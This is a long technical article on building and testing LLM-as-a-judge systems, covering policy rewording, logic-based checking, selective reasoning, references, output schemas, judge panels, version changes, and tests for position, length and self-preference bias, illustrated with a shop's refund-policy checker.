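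The results suggest that switching to equivalent wording had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol's judgments, although a test of 200 cases could miss a small effect. The model's weakness was inconsistency, as 6.3% of pairs of identical runs disagreed.

Weng and colleagues propose publishing a Judge Card with each benchmark that records the judge's version, the test date, the policy and data, the output settings, the disagreement between identical runs, the results of each test and the number of unreadable replies. These details are more useful than the overall score. When the team repeated the main test later, Gemini's excess flips fell from 7.6% to 3.2%, possibly because the provider had updated the model. GPT-5.4-mini went from having the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges to having the most, at 6.1%, when the policy was structured differently.

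The shop should therefore test its own policy. It could reword the refund rule without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts change beyond the usual noise. It could also change the limit from 30 to 45 days. The model should then mark a reply that promises 45 days as compliant and still mark one that promises 60 as a violation.

### Letting fixed logic make the decision

Another way to reduce the judge's freedom is to have it report facts and let a program apply the rule. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) does this for non-disclosure agreements, contracts that oblige a company to keep information secret. A language model first turns each of the company's guidelines into a logical formula and a set of true-or-false questions. For each new contract, the system finds the relevant clauses, a model answers the questions and quotes its evidence, and a logic program determines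 whether the contract complies.

One rule concerns contracts that define confidential information too broadly. It needs five facts:

| Symbol | Question about the contract |
|---|---|
| W | Does the definition include written information? |
| M | Must written information carry a confidentiality mark? |
| O | Does the definition include spoken information? |
| C | Must someone confirm spoken information in writing? |
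| V | Does the contract waive marking requirements altogether? |

The contract violates the guideline if

(W and not M) or (O and not C) or V.

Suppose a contract covers written and spoken information and requires marks on documents, but doesn't require spoken information to be confirmed in writing. The first part of the formula is false because M is true. The second part is true, so the program reports a violation and can identify the missing confirmation requirement.

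Malik and colleagues tested the system on five real contracts, checking each against 95 guidelines. This gave 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. "Non-compliant" is the positive class for F1.

| Method, using GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | F1 | Right in all ten repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything compliant | 86.5% | – | – |
| Ask the model directly | 75.8% | 42.2 | 69.1% |
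| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 73.7 | 92.1% |

Asking the model directly was less accurate than never reporting a violation, because it raised so many false alarms. On average, only 31% of the violations it reported were real, compared with 68% for PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard also found 81% of the real violations, while asking directly found 68%.

Clearer rules account for about half of PolicyGuard's gain in accuracy. In the repeated runs, the model was right 76.1% of the time when asked directly. This rose to 84.4% when the prompt included PolicyGuard's more explicit version of each rule. The full system, with its separate questions and fixed logic, reached 93.4%. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by rewriting a vague policy, without building a logic program.

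A stronger model may also need less help. On a smaller set of 160 decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time using the original guidelines in Anthropic's Cowork application. PolicyGuard built on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87.1% of the time, a difference of about three decisions.

Fixed logic makes mistakes easier to trace. In one case, a question about whether information had to carry a mark included the words "at the time of disclosure", a condition the reviewers had not intended, so they corrected the question. In another, the model's answers were right but the formula combined them too broadly, so they changed the formula. In a third, the rule worked as written, but the lawyers decided that the contract needed no action, so they recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged.

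The program can't correct a wrong answer from the model, and it will apply a bad formula every time. The team checked each rule on a contract passage that should violate it, which shows that the rule can flag a violation but not that it leaves compliant passages unflagged. All the results come from one company's confidential guidelines.

### Reasoning only on hard cases

A judge that reasons about every policy is slow, and most cases don't need that reasoning. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model at the bank Capital One to decide when to reason. Given a user's message and a list of policies, the model predicts which policies will be hard to apply, writes out its reasoning only for those, and then gives a separate verdict on every policy.

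During training, the team compared the model's verdict after reasoning with its verdict on the same policy without reasoning. The model received the highest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when reasoning changed a right verdict to a wrong one. Near the end of training, reasoning changed about 23% of the verdicts it was used on from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 6 percentage points.

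The team tested the model on policies from categories that it had left out of training.

| Judge | F1 | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 seconds |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard policies | 88.2 | 7.5 seconds |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.6 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 seconds |
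| Gemma-4-26b, no special training | 88.8 | 3.9 seconds |

Selective reasoning matched full reasoning while taking about two-thirds as long, but it was only 1.6 points better than no reasoning. The larger Gemma model was faster and slightly more accurate than AdaGuard with selective reasoning, though it needs more memory. gpt-oss-safeguard may have done poorly at high effort because its judgments were worse or because its replies ran too long. Either way, more reasoning doesn't necessarily give better labels.

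In the table's F1 scores, a message counts as a violation if it breaks any policy, so a judge can get credit even if it identifies the wrong one. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately, AdaGuard's F1 with selective reasoning was 80.1. Language models generated both the test policies and their reference verdicts, and the researchers propose testing policies from real deployments next.

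## Writing the judge's instructions and choosing the model

The information a judge is given can matter more than the choice of model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the documents that should have supported them. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the three judges' scores were within about 0.02 of each other in each condition.

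### What the judge may see

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price range per square foot.

The judge needs the right source. In another of their tests, it raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with an unrelated document of the same length. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering sensitivity by 2 to 5 points. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source worked almost as well as giving it the whole source. The shop can therefore give the judge only the refund paragraph from its staff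 handbook and the order's delivery date.

A judge's feedback can make answers worse if the judge hasn't seen the instructions the model was given. On a test of following instructions, a model's original answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using feedback from such a judge, they met 70%. When it was asked to revise the original answers without feedback, they met 87%.

Some material, such as a model's reasoning, is better left out of the judge's prompt. Reasoning is partly an argument for the model's answer, unlike an agent's record of actions, which is evidence of what the agent did. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) warns that reasoning can persuade a judge instead of informing it. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right may be no better at checking the reasoning behind it.

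### Reference answers

A reference answer shows the judge one good reply, unlike a policy, which sets out what every good reply must respect. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open judges averaged 72.3% accuracy without a reference and 79.1% with one, and smaller judges gained most. Two other prompts that included a reference reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, so the instructions mattered too. On one writing task in *RAVEL* (2026), removing the reference cut the judge's agreement with human preferences from 92% to 56%, while removing the rubric instead cut it to 72%.

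Kumar and colleagues found that a reference can also make a judge much worse. They asked judges to find errors in news summaries and in answers to questions with a single right answer.

| What the judge saw besides the output | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
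| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it was given only the news article, and 70% when it was also given a correct reference summary. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference as errors.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms when many are. *RAVEL* doesn't fit this rule, because a writing task has many good answers. But its judge only had to give the better of two texts a higher score, so a reference that made it too strict with both would do little harm. The prompt for the shop's error check should include the 30-day limit, which has only one right value. It should not include a sample reply, because the judge might fail a correct reply that lacks the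 sample's apology.

### One criterion per call or several

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared a separate call for each criterion with a single call for the whole rubric. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. It made Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller of the two judges, more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially near the start and middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The test used the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict, so it doesn't measure how well the judges matched people.

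Developers also use separate calls to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. This may be less of a problem than they fear. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had judges score several traits of student essays and compared them with two human raters. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the human rater who showed it more.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three newer low-cost judges on human-labeled data with both separate calls and a single call, and their main conclusions were the same either way. They note that separate calls multiply the number of requests but raise the cost by a much smaller factor. A developer with a small judge should therefore start with separate calls, while one with a stronger judge can test whether a single call gives the same verdicts.

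### Examples

A few labelled examples usually help a judge a little. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) added one human-labelled example per possible label, which raised average agreement with people by about 1%. *CLEV* (2025) gained 2% in macro-F1 from three examples, but the judge sometimes copied the examples' pattern of reasoning on questions that needed a different one. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), most results changed little beyond three to five examples.

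Examples seem to affect a judge's strictness more than its ability to spot problems. *UDHRBench* (2026) had four models judge whether answers were consistent with human rights, with two good and two bad examples in the prompt. The examples barely improved ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but Fanar, which had been too lenient, caught many more of the bad answers. The study removed the four examples from its test data because a judge that has seen the right label for a case will look better than it is.

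The shop should choose examples close to the boundary, such as a reply that promises 31 days. It should also be wary of adding general advice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) added generic rules to the prompt of a small model that answered questions from documents, and the model went from passing 26 of 30 test cases to passing 9. The model wasn't acting as a judge, but generic rules could make a judge worse too.

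### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Many recent models reason at length before they begin their reply, and the reply may also contain a short explanation before or after the verdict.

The evidence that built-in reasoning makes judges more accurate is fairly good. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which tested Qwen3 models, it raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Adding seven examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computing as the reasoning did. But *AltRA-Test* found that raising the reasoning effort of three Gemini models gave a small average gain, with mixed results across data sets.

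The evidence on short explanations conflicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first. On hard comparisons, weaker models lost the most consistency, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. But in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges that gave their verdict before explaining it had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They correctly accepted more of the criteria that an answer met, but also wrongly accepted more of those it didn't. The study suggests that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique when it explains first, and then stick to it.

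One of its two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons before replying, so even its "verdict first" replies followed some reasoning. With such a model, the order of the visible reply probably matters less. With a model that doesn't reason first, the developer should test both orders.

### A "cannot tell" option

A judge may be unable to decide because information is missing, such as the kettle's delivery date, or because the rule allows two readings, as "within a month" did. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that forcing a choice in the second case loses information, and proposes a "maybe" option for when both yes and no are reasonable. The shop needs to know which problem it has, because it can look up a missing date but has to rewrite an ambiguous rule.

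Letting the judge answer "can't assess" complicates scoring. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based judging, by default skips any criterion the judge can't assess and reduces the available points to match. Suppose a refund reply earns 3 points, misses 2, and the judge can't assess an item worth 5. Skipping that item gives a score of 3/5 = 0.6, although the full score would be either 0.3 or 0.8. If judges tend to skip the hard items, the average score will be too high.

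Patel and colleagues instead ask the judge for a confidence value and multiply each item's score by it. An item marked as met with a confidence of 0.6 adds 0.6, while an item marked as not met adds nothing at any confidence. Doubt therefore lowers the score for items marked as met and has no effect on the rest. Reporting the number of "cannot tell" verdicts separately avoids both problems.

### Schemas and unreadable replies

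A program needs to extract the verdict from the judge's reply, so developers usually supply a schema that specifies the reply's fields and the values allowed in each. Some systems enforce the schema through constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing any token that would break the format.

A schema that puts the verdict first can force a verdict the judge hasn't reached. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied pairwise judges whose verdict is read from the first token. Three Qwen3 judges would not have started their replies with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the forced verdict changed 89.7% of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply. Accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy test could easily miss the problem.

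Even with a schema, some replies will be unreadable. *SLMJury* (2026) describes reasoning models that used up a 10-token limit before reaching a verdict. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter stopped the judge from scoring a few items. These failures depend on what the judge is reading, so the remaining replies are not a random sample.

Suppose the shop's judge assesses 1,000 replies and returns 900 readable verdicts, of which 810 are passes. Dropping the 100 replies without a readable verdict gives a pass rate of 90%. If those replies were mostly long ones about disputed refunds, and only 40 deserved to pass, the rate for all 1,000 would be 85%. If the shop knows nothing about them, it can say only that the rate is between 81% and 91%.

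Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. In one extreme case, a benchmark's own program could read only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers on a task, and both were right. The program dropped the rest and reported a score of 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gave 0.2%.

Those were unreadable answers from the model being tested, which the team counted as wrong in its own scoring. An unreadable reply from the judge is different because it gives no information about the answer being judged. The developer can retry the judge, send the case to a person if that fails, and report how many replies were unreadable. Recording a default verdict instead would bias the results. For instance, a program that records "A" whenever it can't read the judge's reply favors whichever answer is labeled A.

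### A valid reply can still be wrong

Berriche and colleagues replaced the benchmarks' own scoring programs with a single judge, GPT-5.4, which graded ten models' answers to 48,662 questions in 486,620 calls. The judge had to reply with the answer it had found, a verdict of correct or incorrect, and a one-sentence justification. Its replies followed this format in 100% of calls on multiple-choice questions and 99.99% on the others.

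This shows that the program could read the verdicts, but not that they were right. People checked a random sample of 80 verdicts and agreed with all of them, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 4%. The team then chose 120 difficult cases, in which the judge had found no final answer or had disagreed with a simple text-matching program. The judge was right on 113 (94.2%). Its errors included giving credit for an answer that the model never settled on and missing a final answer that the model did give.

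Two of the seven errors occurred because the judge's instructions described the wrong answer format for a set of true-or-false questions. The team corrected the mismatch before calculating the scores, but a check for valid output would not have caught it. The 94.2% comes from cases chosen for their difficulty, so the error rate over all the calls was probably much lower.

### General models and trained judges

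A prompted general model is the easiest place to start, because the developer can change its task by editing the prompt. But no single model is best at everything. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four data sets. GLM-5.1 came first on two, and MiniMax-M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro came first on one each.

Developers can also train a model to judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward judges for reasoning their way to correct verdicts. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck their conclusions. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, they beat all other judges of the same size. But *J4R* (2025) found that judges trained this way still guessed on hard problems, choosing a different answer when the order of the answers changed. It proposed a training method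 that makes verdicts less dependent on order.

Some trained judges from 2026 don't write any reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. They compared each one with three low-cost LLM judges on nine datasets. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM judge in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons, and the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. A decision model would suit a team that labels millions of replies, but it can't explain a verdict or write feedback.

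### Panels and shared errors

A panel takes a majority vote of several judges. If each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all get the same cases wrong.

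Real panels fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues describe the overlap with an error correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In their model, the chance q that a judge is right varies from case to case. It follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judges' average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. The majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, averaged over all cases. For judges with 80% accuracy, this gives:

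| Error correlation | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.39 | 82.6% |
| 0.70 | 80.5% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

When Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times, the correlation between samples was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar. A single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority vote of five was right 48.2%. Their formula predicted the panels' accuracy to within 2 percentage points.

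Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of cases, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single model was right on 71.8% of cases, and it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two other data sets.

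That comparison slightly favours the best single model, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify it. The average model scored about 67.5%, so a developer with no labelled data would still have done better with the panel than with a model chosen at random. With labelled data, finding the best judge and using it alone is cheaper.

Adding a different kind of judge may not help either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, when Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the LLM judges gave the same verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 50%.

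### Recording the version

Replacing the judge can change a score even if every answer stays the same, but a newer version is not necessarily a better judge. In Yang and colleagues' tests, moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, whereas moving from one MiniMax release to the next never made a significant difference.

An updated judge model can be unusable with the old settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied a system that used Mistral-Small to select the top 30% of a set of proposals. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the selection changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The effect was smaller in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), where switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 changed the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of models.

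A provider can change a hosted model without renaming it, as Berriche and colleagues point out, so developers may need to record the date of each run as well as the model's name. Storing the chatbot's replies also lets them separate a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot. Suppose the shop's pass rate falls from 80% to 74% in the month that it updates both. If the new judge passes only 75% of last month's stored replies, the change of judge accounts for five of the six points.

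### A complete specification

The shop wants to check its chatbot's refund replies before customers see them. This specification covers the rule on refund terms, and a second call would cover the rule on the warranty.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Judge sees | The customer's message, the chatbot's reply, the refund paragraph of the policy, and the number of days since delivery, which ordinary code calculates |
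| Judge does not see | The chatbot's version or reasoning, or a model reply |
| Instructions | "Decide whether the reply follows the refund policy below. Fail it if it states or implies a different refund period, or offers a refund that the policy does not allow. Ignore tone, length and everything else. If you need a fact that is missing, or if the policy allows two readings, answer 'cannot_tell' and say why." |
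| Examples | "You have 30 days from delivery": pass. "You have 31 days from delivery": fail. An offer of a return label after 40 days: fail. "You are still within the limit", with no delivery date: cannot_tell. None of these appears in the test data. |
| Output | Three fields in this order: `quote` (the words that decide the case, or empty), `reason` (one sentence), `verdict` (`pass`, `fail` or `cannot_tell`) |
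| Output for answer A | `{"quote": "60 days", "reason": "The policy allows 30 days from delivery.", "verdict": "fail"}` |
| Model | One general model with built-in reasoning, at a fixed version and reasoning effort, with a token limit high enough for it to finish |
| Unreadable output | Retry once, then record "unreadable" and send the reply to staff |
| Action | Send passes to the customer, block fails, and pass "cannot_tell" to staff |
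| Record | The full input and raw output, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the settings, and the date |
| Report | The numbers of pass, fail, cannot_tell and unreadable, out of all replies |
| After any change to the model or prompt | Run the old and new judges on the same 200 stored replies before comparing new results with old ones |

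## Testing a judge for consistency and bias

A developer can find many of a judge's faults without human labels, by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how often the verdict changes. Rewording a policy, described earlier, is one such test. For judges that compare two answers, these four cover the most common faults:

1. Repeat the same call with the same settings and the same order. Turn caching off, or the system may simply return the stored verdict.
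2. Swap the order of the two answers.
3. Lengthen an answer without improving it, and see whether the judge prefers the longer version.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on equally good answers from other models.

### The measures

**Test-retest agreement** is the share of repeated verdicts that match:

agreement = pairs of runs with the same verdict / all pairs of runs.

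If three runs give A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of runs matches, so agreement is 1/3.

**Flip rate** is the share of comparisons in which swapping the answers changes the winner:

flip rate = comparisons with a different winner after the swap / all comparisons.

**Position bias** measures how far the judge leans towards one place in the prompt. With A as the answer shown first, and both orders counted,

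position bias = |P(A wins) − 0.5|.

**Length correlation** is the correlation between the length difference, len(A) − len(B), and the verdict, coded as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins.

When the shop compared two versions of its chatbot, the judge's verdict changed with the order of the replies on 15 of 100 messages, a flip rate of 0.15. If the judge picked the first reply in both orders on all 15, it picked the first reply in (85 + 30)/200 = 57.5% of its calls, and position bias is 0.075. If it picked the first reply on 8 of them and the second on 7, position bias is only 0.005, although 15 verdicts still depend on the order. Without ties, position bias is at most half the flip rate.

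Four imaginary judges show why one measure isn't enough. The last column assumes that padding makes an answer slightly worse.

| Judge | Test-retest agreement | Flip rate | Position bias | Prefers the padded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

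The first judge is perfectly consistent but useless, because its verdict doesn't depend on the content of the answers. The third passes both the repeat test and the swap test, and its flaw shows only when an answer is padded.

### How many repeats

In Yagubyan's experiment, described earlier, most of the instability came from a minority of questions. Two judges compared each pair of answers 50 times. On half of the questions, at most 4% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 6% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that judge's most common verdict, but on 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability, and 15 on the least stable questions. A developer could run every comparison three times and do more runs only where the verdicts differ.

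Repeating a judgment reduces random error but can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score each of 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores given by nine people, who agreed closely with one another. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

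### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the repeat, swap and length tests on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments, using 21 judges from nine providers. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, which records people's preferences; 350 from JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer; and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They set the temperature to zero and switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for judges that reason before answering.

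Here are six of the 17 judges that took every test. Test-retest reliability is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when verdicts are identical in every run.

| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.406 | 0.289 |
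| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.437 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.430 | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges, but it also had the largest position bias and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable, yet it came fifth on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias, at 0.002.

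For 9 of the 17 judges, including Qwen, the reported position bias is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible if every verdict names a winner. Ties may be the reason. If ties count toward the total, a judge that declares a tie on 20% of comparisons and splits the rest evenly has a P(A wins) of 0.4, and so an apparent position bias of 0.1, even if order never affects its verdicts. A developer should leave ties out of this measure and report the flip rate next to it.

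Norman and colleagues recommend running the judge at least three times, presenting the answers in both orders, using two different kinds of benchmark, and measuring agreement with a chance-corrected statistic. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, they also recommend that position bias be below 0.10. That limit is lenient, because without ties a bias of 0.10 means at least a fifth of the verdicts depend on the order of the answers.

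Eleven of the 21 judges changed rank by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Rank on MT-Bench means little because all 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The shop needs a judge that detects a wrong refund period, so a test of correctness is a better guide than a test of preferences.

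### How 84.9% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.511

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices on 84.9% of the MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa was 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 points to chance agreement. As mentioned earlier, though, the match rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. If both figures covered the same comparisons, the paper's own estimate of chance agreement, one third, would give

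κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77.

A second study makes it possible to estimate how much the ties matter. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted ties. The best set-up agreed with people 71.0% of the time and had a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of 0.357. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa corresponds to raw agreement of

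0.357 + 0.511 × (1 − 0.357) = 0.686.

Leaving out ties would then account for about 16 of the 34 points, and chance agreement for the other 18. The chance rate in this estimate comes from other judges and a smaller sample, but the RewardBench results are consistent with it. Every pair in RewardBench has a winner, and the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 6 points.

The 84.9% is also a poor measure of progress. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported 85% for GPT-4 on a similar measure that left out ties. People agreed with one another 81% of the time, so a better judge may have little room to score higher.

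### Order effects on other material

The swap test for position bias needs answers that are close in quality but different in content, because a judge can call identical answers a tie. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges passed the test when the answers were identical. When the answers were merely similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges tested and concluded that the problem is now negligible, but that test also used identical answers.

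The size of the effect also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 comparisons in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the summary shown second in both orders in 794 of them, and the summary shown first in both orders in one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in chatbot replies, swapping the versions produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24% of the time for the most consistent judge.

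The direction of position bias can depend on the prompt's layout. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A developer who moves the source text within the prompt should therefore repeat the swap test.

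A judge can lower its flip rate by declaring more ties. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them analyse both summaries before comparing them on each criterion. The two changes together cut the share of verdicts that depended on the order by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders and picked a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. Some of those ties may be right, since the summaries were similar, but a judge that always answered "equal" would have a flip rate of zero. Any report of a flip rate should therefore include the share of comparisons with a consistent winner.

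Judges that score one answer at a time should also be tested for position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a rubric can change which answer scores highest. This happened on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias in the study.

### Padding an answer

Susceptibility to padding already varied greatly between judges in 2023. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the new version before the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

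Norman and colleagues found a correlation between length and verdict of less than 0.011 for every judge, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 2,391 comparisons. They contrast this with studies from 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to length and style. Since 20% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, the drop is large even when both results are expressed as correlations.

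Padding could still sway a judge even when the correlation is near zero. The MT-Bench answers differ in content as well as length, so a preference for long answers might not show up if the longer ones happened to be worse. Soumik tested the same five judges more directly, with 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one.

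| Judge | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues | Preference for the expanded answer, Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to ±0.27, so only the first two preferences are clear. Some expanded answers may also have been more helpful. Still, three judges with almost no length correlation on MT-Bench leaned towards longer answers here, so a low correlation isn't a reason to skip the padding test. The same five judges preferred irrelevant formatting, such as headings and bullet points, more strongly than they preferred length.

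Length mattered more for Zarei and colleagues' summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and the length correlation was about 0.25. After the team held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer one still won 57%, although winners were only about one word longer than losers. A one-word difference can hardly sway a judge, so part of the original effect probably came from the summaries' content.

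A developer who has human verdicts can partly separate length from quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

accuracy when people prefer the longer answer − accuracy when people prefer the shorter one.

If a judge is right on 90% of pairs where the longer answer is better and 70% of pairs where the shorter answer is better, its length bias is the difference, 0.20. A judge that favours long answers only when they are better doesn't lose accuracy on the second group.

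### A judge's own answers

Suppose the shop's judge runs on the same model as version A of its chatbot, and picks A more often than people do. This might be self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the team left open whether the models showed self-preference.

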